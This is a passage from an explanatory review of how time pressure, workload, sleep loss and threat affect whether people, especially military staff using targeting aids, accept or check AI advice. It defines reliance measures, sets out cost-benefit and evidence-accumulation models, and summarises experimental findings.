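# Time pressure, fatigue and combat stress: do they undo trained reliance on AI advice?

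## What is good reliance on AI advice, and what counts as stress?

A decision aid is an automated or AI system that gives a person a diagnosis, cue or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Armed forces use such aids to identify targets and compare courses of action, and they teach staff, mostly in calm conditions, when to accept the output and when to check it. Experiments can test whether that teaching still works when people are hurried, overloaded, short of sleep or afraid, but the experiments are hard to understand without some definitions.

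In an invented case, a staff officer in a brigade command post has been awake for 20 hours. An AI system has marked a vehicle on a drone feed as an enemy missile launcher, and the officer has two minutes to accept the identification or check it against the raw video and a second sensor. Two radio channels are busy, and someone has just warned of incoming drones. If the identification is right and the officer hesitates, the launcher drives off or fires. If it is wrong, the vehicle may be a fuel truck with civilians beside it.

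The case is invented but close to practice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a platform that helps find and identify targets, and with about twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven in this year's war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Such systems are attractive because commanders have to integrate a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* notes. But people can hardly verify the recommendations independently when time is short, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

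### Reliance, trust and error

Reliance is what a person does with advice (accept, check or reject it), while trust is an attitude. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use the standard definition of trust as the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust and reliance often go together, but the officer may think poorly of the system and still accept its output because two minutes allow nothing else.

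Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Calibrated reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, as far as the available information allows. For example, an officer who accepts a false identification after checking that the raw video and the second sensor both support it has made an error, but probably not an error of judgment.

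Researchers also sort errors by what the person did. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when the aid doesn't mark a launcher on the screen and the operator misses it. Both may stem from automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is a related idea, not sharply distinct from automation bias. It means monitoring the aid less closely than the task warrants, typically after the aid has worked for a long time. Because the aid is usually right, an officer can be complacent for months without consequences.

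Under-reliance gets less attention in military debate than over-reliance, though it can kill just as many people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

### Why a higher acceptance rate proves little

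Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (a commission error, if the person acts on it) | Correct rejection |

An acceptance rate counts correct acceptance and over-reliance together. Suppose the aid marks 100 vehicles as launchers and 80 of them are. The invented figures below compare one calm officer with two hurried ones.

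| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm officer | 60 | 4 | 64% | 76 |
| Hurried officer A | 76 | 8 | 84% | 88 |
| Hurried officer B | 68 | 16 | 84% | 72 |

Both hurried officers accept far more advice than the calm one. Officer A makes more correct decisions than the calm officer, who was rejecting a lot of good advice. Officer B accepts advice at the same rate as A but does worse than the calm officer. A strikes four more harmless vehicles than the calm officer and misses sixteen fewer launchers, so A's way of working is still the worse one if a wrong strike is more than four times as bad as a missed launcher.

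*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow its recommendations 66.7% of the time. The users' final accuracy can range from 33.3% in the worst case to 100% in the best, depending on which recommendations they follow.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a formal distinction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation in those cases where it differs from the person's own:

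γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Some of the shortfall, called reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI as often as the real person does. The gap between that result and the person's actual performance is discrimination loss. Officers A and B accept the AI's advice equally often, so the difference in their performance comes from discrimination.

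Researchers have not settled on one test for excessive reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several in current use. One counts reliance as excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. By this test both A and B over-rely, since each accepts 84% of the output of a system that is right 80% of the time. Another counts reliance as excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. By this test neither over-relies, since even B accepts 80% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right. A stricter test also considers what the person would have decided alone. Researchers can therefore observe the same behaviour and disagree about whether it was over-reliance, and a study that reports only a rise in acceptance under stress does not establish whether people over-relied.

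### The main measures

The most direct measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept, compared with the share of right advice they accept. Experimenters usually have people answer alone, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because when they agree, an observer can't tell whether the advice had any influence.

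This two-step design has become close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It is also a little artificial, because the officer in the command post sees the mark on the screen before forming any view. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder.

Percentages from different studies can also mislead, because their denominators differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology staff estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. They counted the correct first estimates that wrong AI advice overturned and divided by all AI-assisted estimates. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same kind of count by only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. If wrong advice overturns 5 answers in 100, and the person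 and the AI initially disagreed in 20, the first method gives 5% and the second 25%.

For numerical judgments the usual measure is weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person ends up travelling:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first estimates an enemy column at 40 vehicles, the aid estimates 60, and the officer settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. Staying at 40 would give 0, adopting 60 would give 1, and moving away from the advice to 35 would give −0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, though about 50% would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and, as *Strategic Advice in the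 Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, becomes unstable when the two are close. It also doesn't measure accuracy. If the column really has 42 vehicles, moving from 40 to 55 made the officer's estimate worse, but the weight is still 0.75.

Another measure is verification, the use of independent information to test advice before acting on it. The experimenter decides beforehand which items are relevant to the decision and records which ones the person opens. An officer who opens the raw video but skips three other relevant sources has checked 25%. Unlike counts of how often people accept advice, this measure can reveal complacency even on trials where the advice is right. But people may open a source without reading it, and a short deadline reduces the number of checks simply by leaving less time for them.

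Trust questionnaires are cheap and common, but they are the weakest evidence on reliance. Kohn and colleagues warn that occasional ratings miss how trust changes during use, and that newcomers to the field tend to write their own scales without validating them. If tired people report more trust in an aid, that alone does not show that they check it less.

### Four stressors and how laboratories produce them

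Psychologists have never agreed on what stress is. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, describes some researchers who define it by the stimulus, so that a deadline or a hot room counts as stressful by assumption, and others who define it by the body's and mind's response. Staal adopts the psychologist McGrath's definition, which depends on how great the demand seems, how able the person feels to cope, and how much coping matters to them. Experiments on decision aids mostly define stress by the stimulus, because experimenters can control it. But a countdown in an online study with nothing at stake may count as a stressor while causing hardly any stress. Ratings of strain or anxiety help show whether the condition had its intended effect.

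Time pressure means having too little time for a task, and experimenters create it with deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of their images and limited what participants could do on the screen once it expired. They concede that real pathologists feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, which differs from a time limit on each case.

Workload is the amount a person has to do at once. Researchers raise it in the laboratory by adding tasks, such as watching a gauge or answering radio messages, or by including more items in the main task. It overlaps with time pressure because every added task takes time, but a person can be overloaded without a deadline.

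To study sleep loss, researchers keep volunteers awake under supervision, often for a whole night, and compare them with rested people or with their own rested performance. A volunteer who woke at seven in the morning reaches the invented officer's 20 hours at three the next morning. In the field, lost sleep usually comes with physical effort and other hardship, so its effects are harder to isolate. Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance*, reviewed research on how such operations affect vigilance, reaction time, working memory and reasoning. These measures don't show what a tired soldier does with a recommendation, so they don't measure reliance.

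Threat is the hardest kind of stress to produce ethically, so experimenters usually substitute the prospect of an electric shock, though fear of a shock is very different from fear of a drone strike. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenters fixed electrodes to each participant's wrist and adjusted the current until the participant rated it four on a five-point scale, very unpleasant but not painful. Participants then worked through alternating blocks of trials, with an on-screen message telling them whether they were safe or at risk of shock. They received only four shocks in 480 trials, because anticipating a shock is enough to cause stress. The experimenters also told them that the shocks did not depend on performance, so that fear would not be mixed with an incentive to answer well. *Exploring the use of visual predictions in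 social scenarios* describes a similar procedure, in which participants received shocks on about 8% of threat trials and rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 after every block.

The officer in the command post faces all four stressors at once. Experiments usually vary only one, which makes its effect easier to identify but makes the conditions less like combat.

### What calm training teaches, and what people fear will happen to it

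The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that all West Point cadets learn core skills in working with AI. Reliance training tends to explain how an aid works and where it fails, and to give trainees practice cases and feedback. Some courses include wrong advice so that trainees either catch the error or suffer the consequences of missing it. Trainees are normally rested, unhurried and safe while they do this training.

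The worry is that good reliance on AI advice will not last under stress. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes in the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* that stress, fatigue and information overload already dispose leaders toward mental shortcuts, and that AI is a perfect shortcut. He says only that a sleep-deprived unit "might" show a sharp rise in such errors, doubts that civilian findings carry over automatically, and wants the Army to run the experiments. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, also sees stress and organisational pressure making decisions less reliable, especially on compressed timelines. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI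 targeting may move faster than humans can check it.

The worry bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **Stress changes reliance.** People under a given stressor treat advice differently from people without it. The alternative is that they get slower or less accurate at the task and use the aid much as before.
2. **The change is toward acceptance.** Stressed people could also check more, or fall back on their own judgment. And for the worry to be justified, they must accept more wrong advice, at a cost that the right advice they also accept does not make up for.
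3. **Calm training does not survive stress.** Testing this takes people who have had the training, some of whom then work under stress and some in calm, and ideally untrained people in both conditions too. A stress effect in untrained volunteers leaves this claim untested.
4. **Training under stress does better.** The usual candidate is stress-exposure training, also known as stress inoculation training. Robson and Manacapilli, in RAND's *Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (2014), describe its stages: trainees learn how stress affects them, acquire skills for coping with it, and then practise their job under conditions that approximate the real ones. A fair test would compare it with the same amount of calm practice, on advice that is sometimes wrong.

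Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, training might fail under stress because people become too suspicious of the aid, which would make the third claim true and the second false. Any of the claims might also hold under a deadline but not after a night without sleep.

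## How could stress change whether people check advice?

Psychologists and economists have several accounts of how people under strain handle information. Applied to a machine's advice, they differ on whether strain makes people check it more or less. According to some, a stressed officer accepts the launcher identification unchecked, while according to others, the officer checks it more carefully than usual or barely notices it.

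The best-known general theory doesn't help much in choosing between them. It holds that performance improves with arousal up to a moderate level and then declines, in an inverted U. Kavanagh (2005), in *Stress and Performance*, a RAND review for the military, broadly accepts this curve and says that heat, lost sleep and danger trigger much the same bodily response. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) calls the theory untestable, because it can explain almost any result afterwards but a platoon leader can't use it to predict how people will react to particular conditions. The theory also doesn't predict how stress affects reliance, since worse performance could mean accepting too much advice or too little.

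### Weighing the cost of a check

Suppose a person treats a check as an investment of time and effort. Checking is then worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. With p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and L = 100, a check is worth 8. Someone who can check at a cost of 5 should do so, and someone who would have to pay 12 should accept the advice. The second person will accept every wrong recommendation the aid makes, which looks like total over-reliance. But accepting is rational here, because the checks would cost more than the errors they prevent.

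A deadline raises c, because time spent on the raw video is taken from other tasks. It also lowers d, because people miss things when they rush. If d falls to 0.4, the check is worth only 4, so it is no longer worthwhile even when c is 5. Added workload also raises c by taking up time. Threat could make checking more or less worthwhile. It may raise L by making a mistake more serious, but if the launcher might fire while the officer checks, that danger adds to c.

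The inequality also assumes that a check never makes things worse, but a tired or hurried officer may look at the video and overturn a correct identification. If that happens in 5% of the cases where the aid is right, and each such mistake also does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The value of the check drops from 8 to 3.5.

Some evidence suggests that people trade effort against reward in this way. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In a study of 114 people, participants accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a small exploratory study, the display changed colour wherever the AI's route had gone through a wall,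 and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted the wrong answers. These experiments varied pay, difficulty and explanations but not stress, so they don't show whether frightened or exhausted people still weigh effort against reward sensibly.

People can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. In its example, κ is 5 minutes, a detected error takes 10 minutes to repair, and an undetected one takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time (5/(600 − 10)). The best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / 0.85%), or about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. With only two minutes, a person would find about a third of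 the errors.

Suppose that fatigue doubles κ to 10 minutes. By the same formulas, the best checking time rises to almost 18 minutes, and the share of items that end up wrong doubles from about 0.85% to 1.7%. A tired person can therefore be right to check for longer and still let more errors through. If people in an experiment check for longer after a sleepless night, the researchers need to measure errors too.

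How much people check advice depends on the error rate they believe it has. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When the reviewer was told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

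Reliance courses mostly try to correct p, whereas a deadline changes c and d. An officer could therefore remember everything the course taught, apply it correctly and still stop checking under a deadline. That would look like a failure of training, but a quicker way to check might help more than extra classroom hours on the aid's weaknesses.

A time limit can also rule out doing a task without AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. When time or attention is tight, some workers who would rather avoid the AI don't have enough of it to do the job themselves. If they are also poor at spotting errors, they accept the AI's output unchecked. The model has sharp thresholds, so a small difference in workers' ability to spot errors can determine whether they check.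 Real people probably change more gradually, but a unit that copes well with a rising workload could still stop checking rather suddenly.

Huang and colleagues also separate what is rational for the worker from what is good for the institution. In the example above, the check is worth 8 to the officer but takes effort equivalent to 12, so the officer skips it. If L = 100 covers only the consequences for the officer and the full loss, including harm to civilians, is 200, the check is worth 16 and should happen. Saving effort can make decisions worse even without such a conflict. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses people who can put effort into gathering more information after receiving AI advice. In some cases their best response is to gather less, which leaves them better off overall because it saves effort but makes the decision itself worse.

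### Deciding on less evidence

A different account uses the drift-diffusion model of quick choices, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for accepting the advice and one for rejecting it. The drift, v, is the average direction and strength of the evidence, and it is positive if the evidence supports the advice and negative if it contradicts it. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. Advice can move the starting point, z, closer to the "accept" boundary, so that accepting requires less evidence than rejecting. A deadline typically makes people settle for less evidence, which the model represents as a smaller a.

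With the "reject" boundary at 0, the "accept" boundary at a, and noise of one unit, the chance of accepting is

P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose the advice puts the starting point 60% of the way from rejection to acceptance (z = 0.6a). A calm person with a = 2 who sees evidence against the advice (v = −1) accepts wrong advice about 19% of the time. If a deadline halves a to 1, the figure rises to 36%. When the evidence supports the advice (v = +1), the same deadline lowers acceptance of correct advice from 93% to 81%. The hurried person is therefore worse at telling good advice from bad.

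The overall acceptance rate would hide this change. If the aid is right 80% of the time, that rate falls from 78% to 72% under the deadline, even though people accept almost twice as much wrong advice. Deference doesn't explain all of the increase. The same deadline would raise wrong acceptances from 12% to 27% even with the starting point exactly halfway, where the advice exerts no pull.

Signal detection theory measures discrimination (d′) separately from bias (c), the general tendency to accept or reject. (This c is unrelated to the cost of a check.) *Beyond AI advice* applies both measures to advice-taking, where a negative c means a tendency to accept. In the last row of the table, the deadline also strengthens the pull of the advice.

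| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (a = 2, z = 0.6a) | 93% | 19% | 2.3 | −0.28 |
| Deadline (a = 1, z = 0.6a) | 81% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.26 |
| Deadline and stronger pull (a = 1, z = 0.8a) | 92% | 62% | 1.1 | −0.86 |

The deadline alone halves discrimination and leaves bias almost unchanged. Only the last row fits the common worry that hurried people defer to machines. Even then, accepting more of the aid's advice tends to improve decisions when the aid is much more accurate than the person.

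*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), gives mixed evidence on which row is closer to real behaviour. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice worked mainly by shifting the starting point of their decisions, and time pressure generally strengthened the pull toward agreement. With enough time, however, people leaned against the AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure weakened that aversion but did not increase reliance on the more accurate AI. Shaw and Nave (2026) also examine speed and deference.

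Advice may act through the drift rather than the starting point, though. The starting point is a natural place to represent a prior leaning, and *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (2016) found that the model fitted people's judgments of motion better when the previous decision could shift the starting point. But in *A race to belief* (2025), which fitted the model to choices between AI and human informants, the average starting point was close to the middle. The preference came from the drift, which ran toward the AI on matters of knowledge and toward the human on social ones.

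Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that how people use advice can depend on how reliable the aid is. In a simulated air traffic control task, people mostly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an adviser. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they added its advice directly to the evidence, as if they had seen it for themselves. People who did this more also reported more trust in the aid.

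Suppose such advice adds 0.5 to the drift in its own favour. When the advice is wrong, the drift is then −0.5 instead of −1, and the calm person from the table accepts it 36% of the time. Halving the boundary raises that to 48%. An officer who has worked with a very reliable system for months may therefore be prone to accepting wrong advice before any stress begins, and a deadline increases that risk.

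### Trying harder when tired

The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model suggests that sleep loss does not lead straight to the same result, even though tired people find effort unpleasant. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* (Flood and Keegan, 2022) explains that, in this model, people run well-practised tasks more or less automatically as long as conditions are easy. When an internal "effort monitor" detects that demands exceed what automatic control can handle, a higher level of control takes over. It can then increase effort to protect the main task or lower the standard that the person is trying to meet.

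People can make only so much extra effort, so protecting the main task has side effects, which Hockey calls latent decrements. People neglect peripheral tasks, use less demanding strategies on them, or become irritable and work less well with others. An officer might identify vehicles as accurately as ever but miss radio calls. A commander who looks only at the identifications won't notice a problem until the officer can't make any more effort.

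Some evidence fits this pattern. In *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, people who stayed awake in a laboratory became worse at a simple vigilance test but kept up their performance on an engaging task with a simulated robotic arm. Their scores on the robotics task rose slightly, but the improvement was not significant once the analysis allowed for practice. *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep* offers a similar explanation: tired people can partly preserve performance by using more mental control, but the task then feels harder. Military results are less consistent. Flood and Keegan describe one study of survival training with mock interrogations in which only simple reaction time suffered, while performance on complex tasks held up or improved. Other studies of such training found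 worse attention, memory and reasoning.

For advice, the prediction depends on what the person regards as the main task. An officer who sees the job as getting each identification right will keep checking, and may even check more because they know they are tired and prone to mistakes. For an officer who sees the job as clearing a queue of alerts, checking is a secondary task and easy to drop. Training and orders could influence which view officers take, for example by telling them that an identification isn't finished until they have looked at a second source.

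People under stress may also lower their standards. Flood and Keegan doubt that soldiers in combat can do this, because others usually set their targets, and they ask for research on the question. But a superior can count an officer's completed identifications much more easily than judge how thoroughly the officer checked each one, so thoroughness may be one of the few standards that a tired officer can lower without anyone noticing.

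In the drift-diffusion model, fatigue can lead to the same decisions as hurry but make them slower. Suppose tiredness halves the strength of the evidence, so that v is −0.5 or +0.5, but the person stays as cautious as before, with a = 2. The tired person then accepts 36% of wrong advice and 81% of correct advice, the same as the hurried person, but takes on average four times as long to decide. If the tired person makes an extra effort and doubles the boundary to 4, accuracy returns to the calm level, but each decision takes on average four times as long as when rested. Compensating in this way takes time, so sleep loss combined with a deadline could be much worse than sleep loss alone.

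The cost-and-benefit account can explain the same feelings of effort but reach the opposite conclusion, because effort is part of c. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes Hockey's model as one of motivation, in which people give up comfort to protect an active goal. So the two accounts differ mainly over how much the goal is worth to the person. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may accept the discomfort for one night, but it is harder to say whether soldiers do so in the third week of an operation.

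### Narrowed attention and early closure

Threat may change what information people look at before they weigh any of it. Kavanagh credits the psychologist Easterbrook (1959) with the idea that people under stress screen out peripheral information, and cites Keinan (1987) among the sources for the idea that stress makes thinking rigid and narrow. Keinan was concerned with premature closure, or settling on an answer before considering all the options.

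A narrower focus can help when it excludes irrelevant information, but it does harm when the information that would expose an error is at the edge of attention. If the AI's mark is in the middle of the screen and the second sensor is behind a menu, a frightened officer is likely to act on the mark. The same narrowing leads an officer to rely too little on the aid if he is listening for drones and the aid is a small window in the corner. The Vincennes case suggests that a prominent threat can draw attention away from a machine's advice as well as from the evidence against it.

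Attentional control theory explains why stress might especially disrupt checking. As Flood and Keegan summarise the theory, anxiety draws attention away from a person's goals and toward whatever stands out. It mainly impairs the ability to resist distraction and to shift between tasks. Checking needs both abilities, because the officer has to look away from the highlighted vehicle, open another source and compare the two while ignoring the noise outside. Anxious people can often still get the right answer by working harder, so the strain may not show in their accuracy for a while.

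Premature closure makes people more likely to settle on whichever answer comes first. An officer who sees the mark before forming a view may therefore settle on the machine's answer. In the usual two-step experiment, participants give their own answer before they see the advice. If threat makes them cling to that answer, the experiment will show less use of advice under threat, even though the same tendency could increase its use in a command post where officers see the mark first. Experimenters could test this by giving some participants the advice before they answer and others the advice afterwards, with and without threat.

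### A shift to intuition, but whose?

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate analysis. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people move between the two and that many judgments mix them. Kavanagh's review links stress to greater use of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Together, these ideas suggest that stressed people will analyse less, but not necessarily that they will accept what the machine recommends. Hay makes that further inference in describing AI as a perfect shortcut for a stressed leader.

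People who fall back on rules of thumb under stress won't necessarily defer to the AI. "The system is usually right" is a rule of thumb, but so are "trust your own eyes" and "that thing always mistakes fuel trucks for launchers". An experienced image analyst may recognise a vehicle at a glance and find the machine's recommendation less intuitive than their own judgement. Someone new to the job, with no first impression worth trusting, has a better reason to rely on the aid. Kavanagh also reports that stressed people tend to yield control to their superiors, so an officer might pass the decision up the chain of command instead.

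More deliberate thinking doesn't always help people rely on advice appropriately. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think more carefully, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. If slower thinking can make people more suspicious of all advice, faster thinking could sometimes make them less suspicious.

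Dual-process theory is therefore the least useful of these accounts for predicting the direction of stress's effect. It becomes testable once researchers measure a person's first impression, and their habitual attitude to the aid, before the stress begins. Training matters too, because practice can turn a deliberate procedure into a habit. A trainee who has opened the second sensor hundreds of times may do it under fire without thinking, whereas one who has only learned in a lecture that AI makes mistakes has to remember the lesson and act on it.

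### Predictions for each stressor

More than one account can be true at once, since a deadline can make checks harder to fit in and also make people settle for less evidence. But the accounts lead to different predictions. If people skip checks mainly because of the time and effort involved, higher rewards or easier checks should restore verification. If they are settling for less evidence, they should answer faster and make more errors, whether the advice is right or wrong. If they are compensating for stress, they should do worse on secondary tasks and report more effort. If their attention has narrowed, screen layout should matter more than usual. The predictions below are derived from the accounts, and several depend on conditions that experimenters can vary.

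| Stressor | Cost and benefit | Evidence accumulation | Compensatory control | Narrowed attention and closure | Dual process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Less checking, because checks cost more and catch less | More wrong advice accepted and more right advice rejected | Side tasks slip first, but the clock limits extra effort | People use the most prominent source or the first answer | Faster judgment, toward the aid or away from it |
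| Workload | Less checking, because other work is waiting | Worse discrimination if people settle for less evidence | Checks survive if they belong to the main task, otherwise they go | People may miss the advice or the evidence against it | More rules of thumb, direction open |
| Sleep loss | Less checking if effort dominates, longer checking if errors are just slower to find | Slower and less accurate decisions unless people gather more evidence | More checking on the main task, with neglect elsewhere | No clear prediction | More rules of thumb, direction open |
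| Threat | More checking if errors become costlier, less if delay is dangerous | Worse discrimination if people rush | Protected performance until effort runs out | Acceptance if the aid is central, neglect if it is peripheral | Trust in the aid, in oneself or in a superior |

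## Does time pressure make people accept more advice?

Most accounts of stress predict that people check less when they are hurried. They might then accept more of an aid's output, become worse at telling its good advice from its bad, or make more mistakes of their own. Experiments have found all three effects, which are easy to confuse.

A deadline sometimes makes people accept more advice, most clearly when the advice is already on the screen and checking it takes time. But when 485 people answered questions with an AI chatbot available, a deadline hardly changed how often they followed its wrong answers, although they got many more questions wrong. Time pressure lowers accuracy more reliably than it increases acceptance of advice.

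### When hurried people leaned on the aid

Well before anyone tested the idea with modern AI, researchers had found that hurried people rely more on machines. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people detect targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. They varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time depended more on the aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to get people to use good aids they would otherwise ignore.

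*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2010) studied participants who matched missiles to missions with the help of automation. The experimenters changed the timing toward the end to add pressure. The planners then called on the automation significantly more often, but they did not significantly change their strategies for solving the problem. The extra calls don't show that planners accepted worse proposals, because they may still have examined each one before using it. The pressure also came late in the mission, so practice with the system may have contributed to the increase.

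More recent experiments with AI advice measure acceptance of wrong advice directly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. An inferior medicine earned half credit. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as over-reliance when it matched the AI's recommendation but wasn't the best medicine.

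In the study's main comparison, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a timer showing a recommended but unenforced limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). This is the clearest evidence that time pressure can make people accept more bad advice from an AI.

Even so, accuracy with that kind of advice fell only from 77% to 74%. The AI fell short of the best answer on 40% of puzzles, so the extra over-reliance affected about 7% of all puzzles, and some of those errors still earned half credit. Without AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51% under the timer. Hurried people therefore accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but its benefit over working alone also grew, from 11 percentage points to 23.

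Time pressure also makes experts accept more advice, but the effect is weaker. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology staff judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. More than half of the staff had over 15 years' experience, and the model was highly accurate on about half of the images. With the 10-second countdown, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

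Their version of that measure ignores direction, however:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If someone moves from 40 to 35 after seeing advice of 60, the usual formula gives −0.25, but this one gives 5 / (25 + 5), or about 0.17, as if the person had moved toward the advice. Two estimates made two weeks apart will differ somewhat even if the person ignores the AI, and this formula counts the difference as reliance. If a countdown makes people less consistent, the result can rise even when they don't defer to the AI any more than they would without it.

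Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that does take direction into account. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports a real shift toward the AI, though noisier first estimates would also change the weights in this way. A modest increase in reliance is likely, but 0.06 is a small change on a measure with these weaknesses.

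The countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Those mistakes were larger under pressure, with an average error of 28 percentage points instead of 19, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely, and with 19 cases on each side, chance could easily explain the gap. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reported that alignment with the AI in those cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but chance could easily explain that difference too.

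Time pressure may have weakened one bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined the same task for confirmation bias, here the tendency to follow the AI more closely when it agrees with one's own mistaken estimate. The experts showed this bias, but it appeared weaker under the countdown, even though they relied on the AI more overall. Perhaps the countdown left them less time to compare the AI's answer with their own.

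### When hurried people got worse at sorting advice

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, people classify only about 55% of such reviews correctly. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the reviews, so copying it would have been no better than guessing.

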